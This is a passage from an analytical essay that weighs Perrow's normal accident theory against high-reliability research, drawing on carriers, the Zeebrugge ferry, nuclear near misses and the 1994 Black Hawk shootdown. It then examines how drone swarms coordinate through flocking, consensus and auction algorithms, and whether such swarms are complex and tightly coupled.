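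These statements are compatible if the crew understands each piece of equipment well but no one understands the whole pattern of work. Perrow's variable concerns interactions, so understanding each part well does not make a system linear. However, people can see most of the interactions on a flight deck. The crew can see an aircraft parked in the wrong place, whereas reactor operators cannot directly see the water level in a sealed vessel.

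Coupling also varies with the activity. One of the researchers tried the scale model that crews use to plan where aircraft stand, and jammed the deck so completely that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard. The crowded deck is tightly coupled, but the landing approach is much less so because it can be aborted. Carriers probably belong somewhere in the middle of Perrow's chart, closer than air traffic control to the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems, but well short of a nuclear plant.

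Dulac and colleagues also question the safety record. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley team, proposed asking how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the answer is tens of thousands, it is a high-reliability organization. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organization that survives would pass, because one can imagine a disaster at every second of the day. A later definition, in *Whatever your job is, we are all about doing that thing*, a study of elite air force teams, is that high-reliability organizations have fewer major accidents than one might expect. This has a related difficulty, because it requires an estimate of how many accidents to expect.

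Dulac and colleagues would compare accident rates for a given activity over a given time. They say the rate for carrier landings is relatively high but give no figures.

Their evidence from combat is weaker. They suggest that carriers would be less reliable in war, citing the grounding of the *Enterprise* and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes*, but the *Vincennes* was a cruiser, and the *Enterprise* struck a rock off San Diego during an exercise. The grounding better supports a warning from the Berkeley researchers, who suspected that the Navy had packed too much into that exercise.

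### Local decisions with distant effects

La Porte and Consolini reported another rule on carriers, that whoever sees a problem owns it until he solves it or someone better placed takes over. Dulac and colleagues think the rule works only in loosely coupled systems. Where everything affects everything else, people who each solve the problem in front of them can together produce a disaster. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people.

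The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen diagrammed the decisions that led to the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Different people had decided how to design the ship and the harbour, load cargo and passengers, schedule the crossings and operate the ferry, and none of them knew how their decisions would affect the others. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge, for example, did not reach the ferry's upper deck, so the crew took on ballast water to lower the bow. The ship then left port with its bow still low, which made open doors far more dangerous.

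This is strong evidence that sensible local decisions can combine to cause an accident, but it is poor evidence against the carriers' rule, because nearly all of these people were designers and managers in separate offices, not sailors acting on their own initiative. The company's managers had also turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut.

The official inquiry found that the man whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and that the boatswain, probably the last person to leave that deck, left them open because closing them was not part of his duties. On a carrier, the boatswain would have been responsible for dealing with the open doors. The rule that Dulac and colleagues criticize might well have saved the ferry that day, though it would not have fixed the badly matched ramp.

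Some local decisions return the system to a condition everyone expects, such as closing a door that everyone assumes is closed. Others change the conditions for other people, such as trimming a ship by the bow to suit a ramp, and someone with a wider view needs to know about these decisions.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American military's control of its nuclear weapons as his test case. The case was fair to the Berkeley side because the organizations spent heavily on safety, had backup equipment and drilled disciplined crews, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. If the high-reliability researchers were right, the records should have contained few dangerous incidents.

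Sagan found many close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order to take off. Pilots of interceptors carrying nuclear weapons believed that war had begun and headed for the runway, until an officer drove out and signalled to them to stop. The alarm network was meant to make the bases safer, but it spread the false alarm to Wisconsin. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better than high reliability theory did, and that luck had played a part in the good safety record.

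Sagan's findings on discipline are a problem for Weick. Military units live apart from civilian society and train their members intensively, so they can instil common premises about as well as any organization. Sagan found that the same isolation and loyalty could lead people to hide mistakes and distrust outsiders. Shared premises can therefore make local decisions fit together while keeping problems hidden from senior commanders. A headquarters that relies on subordinates to act correctly without supervision may be the last to learn of their mistakes.

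La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had turned a set of field observations into a rival theory that the Berkeley researchers had never proposed. They had described how some organizations avoided disaster for long periods, but had not claimed that good organization could always prevent accidents. He saw the two bodies of work as complementary.

The reply is fair to what the Berkeley researchers wrote, but if their findings do not show that organization can make a complex, tightly coupled system safe, they do not refute Perrow. Sagan's test could not settle the matter either, because a near miss looks like a warning to someone who expects accidents and like a successful recovery to someone who expects reliability. *High reliability organizations* leaves open whether any arrangement consistently reduces accidents or whether the ideal organization is "more chimera than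 reality".

### Centralized control, decentralized execution

Air forces have their own formula for combining the two forms of authority, which grew out of the fighting in Tunisia in 1942 and 1943. Allied ground commanders wanted aircraft over their own troops, and the air forces struggled to gather enough of them in any one place. In July 1943 the US War Department issued Field Manual 100-20, which required that a single air commander control the available aircraft so that he could concentrate them where they mattered most. Later doctrine condensed the idea into the phrase "centralized control and decentralized execution". One commander plans and coordinates the whole air operation, and subordinates have the authority to carry out their parts of it.

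The formula assigns different decisions to different levels. Dividing a limited number of aircraft among many targets requires a view of the whole campaign and can usually wait for the next day's schedule. The pilot must decide immediately how to approach a target through cloud and gunfire, and he knows more about it than anyone at headquarters. The formula therefore meets both of Perrow's demands as long as the pilot's choices affect little beyond his own mission.

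In 2021 the US Air Force changed the wording in its basic doctrine to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". Under distributed control, a commander can delegate planning and coordination to subordinates in several places, partly because an enemy could destroy or cut off a single headquarters. The term refers to the authority of human commanders, not to distributed control among drones.

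US doctrine connects the parts through commander's intent, a statement of purpose and limits within which subordinates choose their own actions. It is meant to let them keep working towards the commander's goal without further orders when the plan no longer fits events. *Striving for safety* treats it as a way to match authority to information. Senior officers set the goals, and officers in the field, who can see the local situation, choose the actions. David Marquet, a retired US Navy captain whom Leadership Reverie cites, describes the alternatives as "pushing information to authority" and "pushing authority to information". Commander's intent is an attempt at the second, with the commander also passing down some of his reasoning.

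Like Weick's shared culture, commander's intent centralizes the premises of a decision. A commander can write a new statement of intent for each operation, whereas a culture takes years to form. But a written statement is easier to misread. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer whose work on intent is cited in *Striving for safety*, gave company commanders orders from their battalion commanders, confronted them with an unexpected situation, and compared their decisions with what the battalion commanders wanted. The decisions matched in only about a third of the cases. Where they differed, the company commander may sometimes have had the better idea, but a commander who relies on a statement of intent to coordinate several units cannot count on that.

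### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights, and the helicopters were carrying American and allied officers and Kurdish civilians. The weather was clear. An AWACS radar aircraft was flying overhead. Its crew's job was to control air traffic in the zone, and they had been in contact with the helicopters that morning. Scott Snook, an American army officer, reconstructed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

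On paper, the operation had both kinds of authority. Headquarters issued a daily flight schedule, identification codes, radio frequencies and a rule that fighters should sweep the zone before anyone else entered it. Within those limits, the crews carried out their own missions. But by 1994, the Army helicopters routinely entered the zone before the fighters. They stayed on a radio frequency the fighters were not using. They also transmitted the wrong identification code for the zone, because nobody had made sure their crews knew the right one. The fighter pilots' schedule did not show when the helicopters would be there.

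The lead pilot found two unknown aircraft on his radar and reported them to the AWACS, but the controllers did not tell him about the Black Hawks. He interrogated the helicopters electronically and got no reliable reply. He then flew past them and mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet type that Iraq used. His wingman radioed "Tally two", meaning that he saw two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, the two pilots fired.

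Snook found no single error large enough to explain the accident. He attributes it mainly to what he calls practical drift, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. For long periods the fighters, the helicopters and the AWACS crews had little to do with one another, and each group adjusted the rules to suit its own work. The adjustments were mostly sensible and did no harm. A helicopter crew that lands often in mountain valleys, for instance, has good reason not to keep changing radio frequency. But each group assumed that the others were still following the original rules. When the fighters met the helicopters, the groups became tightly coupled within minutes, and their different practices conflicted.

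Local freedom had made the central plan's assumptions false without anyone at headquarters knowing. Headquarters believed that its plan described what was happening in the air, while the pilots believed that anything unannounced in the zone was hostile. Sagan's findings point to the same danger, but nobody in northern Iraq needed to hide anything, because people had no reason to mention a practice that had become normal.

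The AWACS was the nearest equivalent to the carrier's listeners. Several people on board had information about the helicopters, and the senior officers there could have called off the fighters, but none did. Snook argues that having so many people responsible was part of the problem, because each could assume somebody else was watching the helicopters. On a carrier, each person who notices a problem has a duty to call a halt. The AWACS crew were also on their first mission of that deployment, whereas a carrier's crew prepares for many weeks before sailing.

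The pilots could easily have held fire, circled and asked again, because the helicopters were flying slowly and posed no immediate threat to the fighters. The pilots had the authority to fire on aircraft they identified as hostile, and they used it after misidentifying the helicopters. Decentralized execution let them make a local decision with an irreversible effect on people in another service, and dividing decisions between levels is least reliable in that situation.

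The carriers and the shootdown suggest that two kinds of dual authority are fairly robust. One is the right to stop, provided that the system is designed to stop safely. The other is the combination of central goals with local choice of methods, provided that the effects of those choices stay local or quickly become visible to everyone affected. Switching authority with the tempo also works for familiar kinds of trouble. None of these arrangements has been shown to work in the case Perrow had in mind, a failure that nobody understands in a system that leaves no time to investigate it.

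All of them require a great deal of the people at the bottom, who must know the common plan well enough to notice when events depart from it, tell others when they change their own practice, and be willing to contradict someone of higher rank. These abilities fade without practice. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose preparation the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment had risen.

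## How drones coordinate without a central controller

Drones in a swarm coordinate by exchanging numbers and running the same short calculation on them many times a second, whereas carrier crews rely on constant talk and practice at the same tasks. Engineers have designed calculations that keep a group in formation, bring its members to a common value or divide targets among them, although no drone or ground computer has complete information about the swarm. These methods are the best evidence against Perrow's premise that tight coupling needs central decisions, because he based it on the speed and overview of people at the top.

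The methods fall into three families. Flocking rules govern how drones move near one another, consensus algorithms let the drones agree on the value of some quantity, and auctions divide tasks among them.

### Flocking rules

In 1987 the American programmer Craig Reynolds published three rules for animating flocks of birds on a computer. Each simulated bird reacts only to the birds near it:

- Separation: it steers away from neighbours that are too close.
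- Alignment: it matches its speed and direction to the average of its neighbours.
- Cohesion: it steers towards the average position of its neighbours.

If a bird at the edge swerves round an obstacle, alignment makes its neighbours swerve, and then their neighbours, so the turn spreads through the flock without a leader. Drones can follow the same rules if they receive one another's positions and velocities by radio or measure them with cameras.

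The rules do not set a destination for the flock. In 2006 the control engineer Reza Olfati-Saber showed that groups following only such rules generally split into fragments, but stay together if each member also steers towards a common goal. Somebody therefore has to choose a goal and get it to every drone, even though each drone works out its own path.

Alignment has the best-developed mathematics of the three rules because it is a form of consensus. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) treats it as a group settling on a common velocity. In a flock, a drone's neighbours are whichever drones are close to it, so the network changes as the drones move.

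### Consensus

Control engineers say that a network has reached consensus when all its members hold the same value of some quantity, such as a heading, a meeting point or the position of a target. In the simplest method, each drone repeatedly moves its own value towards those of its neighbours:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + ε Σ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

xᵢ is the value drone i holds, the sum runs over the neighbours j whose messages drone i receives, and ε is a small number that sets how far xᵢ moves each time.

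Suppose four drones fly in a line, and each exchanges messages only with the drones next to it. They are tracking a truck on a road. The first three have its old position, 0 metres, while the fourth has just measured it at 40 metres. In the first round, the third drone's neighbours have estimates of 0 and 40, which differ from its own estimate of 0 by a total of 40. With ε set to 1/3, it raises its estimate by a third of that total, to 13.3. The fourth drone's only neighbour has an estimate of 0, so the fourth lowers its own estimate by the same amount, to 26.7.

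| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| Many | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On every link, one drone gains exactly what the other loses, so the total stays at 40 and the only value all four can share is the average, 10. After fourteen rounds, every drone is within a metre of that average. The first drone never receives a message from the fourth, but the fourth's measurement affects its value from the third round on, because information travels one link per round.

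This answers Perrow's argument from overview, because the drones reach an average that depends on all four starting values, although no drone ever has all four.

But 10 metres is wrong, because the drones have averaged three old positions with one new one. Consensus guarantees that the drones agree on a value, but not that the value is correct. Designers can improve the result by giving better measurements more weight. In this method, a drone with a good measurement then changes its value more slowly. If the fourth drone has three times the weight of each of the others, the group settles at 20. A more elaborate method would also use the age of each measurement. In every version, someone has to decide beforehand what makes a measurement good.

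The size of ε matters too. Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that the method works in any connected network with two-way links if ε is smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has. In the line of four, that means below 1/2. With only two drones, each has one neighbour, so the limit is 1. If ε equals 1, a drone holding 0 and a drone holding 40 swap values in every round and never agree.

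Agreement can also be slow. In a line of fifty drones, reducing the disagreement by a given proportion takes about 150 times as many rounds as in a line of four. A few long links help a great deal. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated a hundred agents, each starting with a different number from 1 to 100. With 300 links between nearest neighbours only, the agents took more than twenty times as long to reach the average as they did when some of the 300 links connected distant agents. The nearest-neighbour network needed 1,000 links to come close to the faster speed. Drones with short-range radios tend to form the slow kind of network, so a swarm spread over a long valley may take a while to agree.

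### Stuck drones and broken links

Now suppose that the fourth drone's software has frozen, so it keeps sending 40 regardless of the messages it receives. After two rounds, the other three hold 0, 4.4 and 17.8 instead of 0, 4.4 and 13.3. Their values keep rising towards 40 because the fourth drone's value never falls. After nearly sixty rounds, compared with fourteen for the healthy group, all four hold 40, which looks like perfect agreement.

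Olfati-Saber and colleagues call an agent that keeps its value fixed a leader. Designers sometimes want one, for example to steer a whole formation through a single drone. A leader is equivalent to a drone with infinite weight. The other drones' calculations treat a deliberate leader and a drone with a frozen computer the same way. The first drone in the line has no direct contact with the cause of its error, because it receives messages only from a healthy neighbour whose value is close to its own.

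Two stuck drones prevent agreement if their values differ. If the first drone stays at 0 and the fourth at 40, the second settles at 13.3 and the third at 26.7. Each healthy drone's value is then halfway between its neighbours' values, so the rule no longer changes it and the disagreement is permanent.

A broken link has a similar effect. If the line splits in the middle before the first round, the first two drones stay at 0 and the other two settle at 20. Each pair has reached consensus, and neither can detect from the calculation alone that the other has a different answer.

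Brief interruptions are less serious. The drones can still reach a common value even if their links never connect the whole group at any one moment, as long as the links present over a limited period together connect everyone, and this keeps happening. Whether that value is the average of the starting values depends on the version of the rule. In one popular version, each drone replaces its value with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values, and it is certain beforehand only that the result will lie between the lowest and highest starting values.

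Designers can protect a group against faulty members by adding drones and communication links. Around 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree reliably when f of them may send arbitrary false messages. Four drones can therefore tolerate one faulty member, but not if they fly in a line and each can reach only its neighbours, because the first drone would have nothing to check the second drone's messages against. Tolerating one fault requires at least three separate routes between every two drones, so in a group of four, every pair must be linked directly.

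In a fully linked group, a simple defence is for each drone to ignore the highest and lowest values it receives. The three healthy drones each receive 0, 0 and 40, discard the 40 and one 0, and stay at 0. That is the right response if the fourth drone's computer has frozen, but if that drone was the only one that had seen the truck, the rule discards the group's only accurate measurement.

### Delay

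Messages take time to arrive, and a drone that corrects an old disagreement may overshoot. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, worked out how much delay a network can tolerate. They used a continuous-time version of the method, in which each drone's value changes at a rate equal to the sum of the differences from its neighbours. Every message is late by the same time τ, and each drone compares it with its own value from that same earlier moment. The group reaches the average if and only if

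τ < π / (2λ_max)

λ_max comes from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which describes the network. The matrix has one row and one column for each drone. Each drone's number of neighbours stands on the diagonal, −1 stands wherever two drones have a link, and the remaining entries are zero. Its eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that mathematicians calculate from a matrix, are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement die out. In a line of four, the slowest pattern is a smooth slope from one end to the other. The fastest is a zigzag, in which each drone is above one neighbour and below the next. λ_max is the rate of the fastest pattern, and the smallest eigenvalue above zero, λ₂, is the rate of the slowest, so it limits how soon the whole group agrees.

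The formula follows from considering one pattern at a time. If y is the size of a pattern with rate λ, then y changes at −λ times its value τ seconds earlier. For small delays y shrinks to zero. As the delay grows, y starts to swing past zero and back. When τ reaches π/(2λ), the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late and the swings stay the same size. With any longer delay they grow. The pattern with the highest rate reaches its limit first, so only λ_max appears in the formula.

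The limits in the table apply when a one-metre difference between the values of two linked drones makes each drone change its value by one metre per second.

| Network | λ₂ | λ_max | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | 0.59 | 3.41 | 0.46 seconds |
| Four, all linked to one another | 4 | 4 | 0.39 seconds |
| Fifty, all linked to one another | 50 | 50 | 0.031 seconds |
| Fifty, all linked only to one hub | 1 | 50 | 0.031 seconds |

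Four drones agree almost seven times as fast when each is linked to all the others as when they are linked in a line, but they tolerate slightly less delay. Fifty fully linked drones agree faster still, but they tolerate a delay of only about a thirtieth of a second. A radio network that takes a tenth of a second to deliver a message would be fast enough for the four drones but about three times too slow for the fifty.

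Designers can restore the swarm's tolerance for delay by making each drone respond more gently. If every drone in the fully linked fifty makes only a tenth of the correction, the limit rises to 0.31 seconds. The group then reaches agreement a tenth as fast as before, which is still more than eight times as fast as the line of four. Dense links are therefore a problem mainly when the correction is too strong for the number of neighbours. That number can change in flight, so a correction that works while drones are spread out over a field may cause growing swings when they crowd together over a target.

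One remedy is for each drone to divide its correction by its number of neighbours. No pattern then has a rate above 2, however many drones crowd together, so any delay below about 0.79 seconds is safe. But the group no longer settles at the true average, because drones with more neighbours have more influence on the result. The line of four would settle at 6.7 metres instead of 10.

The hub arrangement does worst. Olfati-Saber and colleagues warn against networks in which a few members have very many links. In the table, fifty drones around a single hub tolerate no more delay than fifty fully linked drones and take fifty times as long to agree. This is a weakness of running consensus through a hub, not of central control in general. A hub that collected all the values, averaged them and sent back the result would need only one exchange of messages with each drone.

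More information can also make a formation unstable. Drones keep formation by a variant of consensus in which each tries to hold set distances from its neighbours instead of matching their values. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose controller is comfortably stable when it moves alone. In a formation of such vehicles, the safety margin shrinks considerably. If one vehicle then starts to use its position relative to one more member of the group, the formation becomes unstable, even though nothing has failed and every vehicle is running the controller that its designers tested.

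The delay limit assumes that a drone uses an old value of its own state. A drone normally knows its own state at once and receives only its neighbours' values late. For this case, *Consensus under Communication Delays*, by Seuret, Dimarogonas and Johansson, shows that a connected network with two-way links reaches agreement however long the delay is, as long as the delay is constant and every drone gives its neighbours the same total weight. The agreed value can still be wrong. In the paper's simulation, four agents start at 0, 5, 15 and 20, so the correct value is their average, 10. If they start calculating before the first messages arrive and count the missing values as zero, they settle at 9.09 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 6.25 with 0.6 seconds and 3.33 with 2 seconds. If they all wait for the first messages, they settle at 10 whatever the delay.

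A swarm could agree quickly and smoothly on a badly wrong number because of a detail in how its software starts up. This failure would be harder to notice than growing swings in the number, which anyone watching could see.

### Auctions

Many missions need drones to do different things. If ten drones all head for the nearest of ten targets, nine are wasted. A central computer could collect every drone's position and calculate the best assignment, but it would need contact with all of them. In an auction, each drone instead calculates the value of taking on a task, usually from the task's importance and the time or fuel needed to reach it, and sends that value to its neighbours as a bid.

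The standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced. It alternates between two phases:

1. Each drone builds an ordered list of tasks for itself. It keeps adding the task that would raise its own total score the most, provided that its bid beats the highest bid it knows of for that task.
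2. Neighbouring drones compare notes on who has won each task, with what bid, and how recent that information is. A drone that learns of a higher bid gives up the task. It also gives up every task it added later, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would be flying to the lost one first.

The drones then rebuild their lists and repeat both phases until nothing changes. Only the second phase is a form of consensus, in which the drones agree on a list of winners and winning bids instead of an average. If the drones exchange messages in step, the process takes at most as many rounds as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant drones.

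Whitten, Johnson and colleagues note that drones close together need to communicate most to settle conflicts over tasks, while distant drones are less likely to choose the same one. Most messages therefore pass between drones that can easily reach each other, which is an advantage over sending everything to one computer.

Choi and colleagues prove that the auction's result is worth at least half as much as the best possible assignment. For example, suppose drone A scores 10 for the first target and 9 for the second, while drone B scores 9 for the first and cannot reach the second. Drone A bids 10 for the first target and wins it, which leaves drone B with nothing to do and a total score of 10. Sending A to the second target and B to the first would have scored 18. The auction missed this assignment because A chose its own best target without counting what B would lose.

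The auction's assignment is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. Each time the auction gives a drone a task, it rules out at most two pairings in the best assignment, the one that includes that drone and the one that includes that task. Neither is worth more than the pairing the auction chose, or the auction would have chosen it instead, so together they are worth at most twice as much as the chosen pairing.

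That argument covers one task per drone. When drones take on several tasks, the guarantee also requires that taking on one task never makes another more valuable for the same drone. Many ordinary tasks meet this condition, since a drone that already has three targets to visit will take longer to reach a fourth. The condition fails when a strike is worth something only if the same drone first identifies the target.

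Results are usually well above the guaranteed minimum. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, the method settled much faster and found better assignments than an earlier auction method. On a simulator that Aurora Flight Sciences built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it also responded faster and tracked targets better than the allocation software then in use.

The guarantee of half the best possible value refers to value as the scores measure it, and it holds only if the drones' information is accurate. If the drones disagree about where things are, the method still avoids giving one task to two drones, but the assignment may be poor. The method also cannot recognize that two tasks on the list are the same. If one drone has recorded the truck at 0 metres and another has recorded it at 40, and the software lists these as two trucks, the auction will correctly assign a drone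 to each, and one of them will fly to an empty stretch of road. A person or another program has to establish what the tasks are before the auction can divide them.

### Tests with real vehicles

The mathematical results cover groups of any size, but researchers have tested far smaller groups with real drones, which have to cope with wind, late messages and imperfect sensors. For *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018), Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues in Budapest flew thirty drones outdoors as a flock that avoided collisions and obstacles without central control. They adapted Reynolds's rules to allow for late messages and the time drones need to brake. Flying well depended on many interacting settings, so the researchers used an optimization program to search for good values in simulation.

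The group went further in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2025), by Boldizsár Balázs and colleagues. A hundred drones, each with its own destination, shared a circular area 250 metres wide and resolved conflicts over the airspace among themselves. The same method worked for up to 5,000 drones in simulation. This traffic is a good test of whether drones can avoid one another at close quarters, but not of whether they can pursue a shared aim, since their destinations differed.

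Swarms are smaller when drones must navigate without outside help. *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022) describes how Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University sent ten palm-sized drones through a dense bamboo forest. Each drone worked out its position from its own cameras, planned its own path and broadcast that path to the others. This is impressive evidence of distributed control under difficult conditions, but the test did not include radio jamming or attempts to mislead the cameras.

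The largest tests have been military experiments with mixed groups of vehicles. In OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, companies tested swarms at urban combat training ranges. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), who work for Northrop Grumman, the company that built the system, report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one operator controlled 174 vehicles at once in November 2021, 84 flying and 90 driving. This indicates how many vehicles one person could command, but not whether all 174 were solving a single problem together.

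Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, tested a method from the same programme that relies more directly on consensus. An operator draws on a map which areas matter most, and each robot spends time in an area in proportion to its importance. To do so, each robot uses consensus to estimate how much time the whole group has already spent there. The operator can use the same drawing for five robots or fifty, and if some drop out, the rest continue the search with less coverage. The researchers ran the method with up to fifty robots in simulation, but with a smaller team of ground robots in the field.

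In those field tests, the robots exchanged messages through a base station, much as mobile phones do. Although the calculation was decentralised, a fault in the base station could have cut off every robot at once. Taranta and colleagues describe the same weakness in another OFFSET system that relied on central access points. Even two vehicles next to each other could exchange messages only if both were connected to an access point. Buildings often blocked these connections, which raised the risk of collisions. Northrop Grumman instead used a mesh network, in which vehicles send messages directly to one another and can relay them for others.

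## Whether a drone swarm is complex and tightly coupled

Perrow's dilemma applies to a drone swarm only if the swarm is both complex and tightly coupled. The answer can differ between three levels: among the drones, between the swarm and its commander, and between the swarm and the wider operation, including friendly units and nearby civilians. Even within one level, a swarm can have slack in one respect and none in another, like the search team that could lose several robots but not its base station.

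### How much slack a swarm has

The case for loose coupling starts with the number of drones in a swarm. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, describes swarms that adjust their behaviour when they lose units, and notes that developers have swapped new drones into a swarm on a small scale. The remaining drones can also re-auction a lost drone's tasks among themselves and do them in a different order. Spare units, easy substitutes and a flexible order of work are signs of loose coupling on Perrow's checklist.

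The argument that drone swarms are tightly coupled rests mostly on timing. Drones in formation cannot postpone their next correction, and in the simplest consensus method, fifty drones that are all linked to one another can tolerate a delay of only about a thirtieth of a second.

Nobody can undo a weapon's effects. The think-tank study *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any enemy radar it finds over a wide area. If the Harpy's targeting proves faulty, its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. A swarm of similar weapons would multiply this problem.

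Perrow's six coupling items give different answers at the three levels:

| Perrow's question | Among the drones | Swarm and commander | Swarm and wider operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the process wait? | No, corrections must arrive in time | Usually during a search, rarely during an attack | Only until a weapon is on its way |
| Can the order of steps change? | Yes, unless one task depends on another | Only in part, since approval has to come before force | Often, unless other units have timed their moves to the swarm's |
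| Is there more than one method? | Many routes, but usually one program | Few, if all orders travel over one radio link | Often, because other weapons or troops can do the job |
| Is there slack? | Spare drones, but little spare flying time | Little, if one person watches every drone | Depends on how much else relies on the swarm |
| Can people improvise a buffer? | Hardly, because software sets the spacing | Yes, if the drones can circle or land safely | Yes, by keeping troops and aircraft out of the area |
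| Are there ready substitutes? | Yes, if the drones are identical | Only if someone else is ready to take command | Seldom, if the target will soon move |

A swarm's slack mostly helps it cope with losing drones. If the enemy shoots one down, another can take its place, but if a drone hits the wrong vehicle, no spare can undo the damage. Specialization reduces the slack further, because an attack drone cannot replace the swarm's only relay. Kallenborn expects some swarms to combine attack drones with others that carry sensors, relay messages or act as decoys.

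### Simple drones and their interactions

Most of the eight items on Perrow's complexity checklist describe a swarm well:

- Proximity: drones crowd together over a target.
- Common-mode connections: they share software, radio frequencies and often satellite navigation.
- Interconnected subsystems: each drone steers by its neighbours' messages, so a bad sensor on one can change the path of another.
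- Feedback loops: in consensus, each drone's value changes its neighbours' values, which then change its own.
- Multiple and interacting controls: every drone runs its own controller, and the controllers affect one another.
- Indirect information: the commander usually sees a map that software has assembled from the drones' reports.
- Limited substitutions: this fits only a swarm with specialized drones.
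- Limited understanding: specialists disagree about this one.

Some roboticists think a swarm is easier to understand than one large machine. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, argue that simple robots with few rules suit a standard engineering method, in which analysts list every way a part can fail and work out the effect of each. They tried it on a swarm of wheeled robots that keep together by radio and surround a beacon. Because the robots were identical and the swarm had no other parts, the list contained only six faults. A robot with a dead radio wanders off and does little harm, and one that cannot sense the beacon makes almost no difference. But a robot whose motors fail while its radio still works can hold the whole swarm in place, because the others keep trying to stay near it.

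A comparable list for a nuclear plant would be far longer, but simple parts can still interact in complex ways. Winfield and Nembrini accept that design errors at the level of the whole swarm are much harder to analyse than errors in one robot. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of mathematical methods for checking robot software, notes that a field test or simulation covers only one instance of a swarm's behaviour, and that a property proved for a certain number of robots may not hold for one more or one fewer. Existing safety standards also cover individual robots but not the behaviour that emerges from a swarm, according to University of Bristol researchers cited in *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

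Engineers understand some swarm behaviour very well. The basic consensus results hold for any number of drones, and designers can use the delay limit to predict when the drones' values will start to swing. A swarm that used only such methods, in conditions that met their assumptions, would be much less complex than a reactor.

A working swarm combines several methods, though, and a problem in one can spread to another. Suppose a position error puts one truck on the list twice, so the auction sends a drone to an empty stretch of road. That drone was also relaying messages, and when it leaves, the swarm splits into two groups that cannot reach each other. Apart from the first error, every part has worked as designed. The commander sees only that half the swarm has stopped reporting, not the position error that caused it.

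Armed forces want some of this complexity. According to *The More-than-Human Biopolitics of Swarming*, an article on military robotics, swarm programmes are meant to produce machines that organize themselves and adapt quickly to changing conditions, as natural swarms do. A commander who wants drones to find solutions that nobody planned has to accept some unforeseen mistakes.

### What happened when robots failed

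Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the common assumption among researchers that a swarm tolerates failures because it has many members. They used ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. No single robot could find the beacon's direction, and the group needed at least five working members to make progress.

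The researchers then made robots fail and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. The baseline, in which a failed robot did not slow the others, was 328 seconds. With one completely dead robot the swarm took 387 seconds, and with two it took 453. A robot that lost only its motors delayed the swarm far more, because it kept signalling and the others kept gathering round it. One such robot raised the time to 879 seconds. With two, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

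The researchers also modelled what happens as such a swarm grows. A bigger group is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to leave a failed robot behind grows in proportion to its size, by about 88 seconds per robot. More robots may fail in the meantime. If a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, the chance that any given robot fails while a swarm of N robots is getting clear is

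1 − e^(−88N/28,800)

where 28,800 is the number of seconds in eight hours. For ten robots the chance is 3 percent. For forty it is about 11.5 percent, which is already more than the 10 percent of failed members that the researchers thought the swarm could bear. The modelled reliability, the chance that enough robots are still working, falls from about 0.97 with ten robots to 0.5 with forty. In this model, adding robots makes the swarm less reliable.

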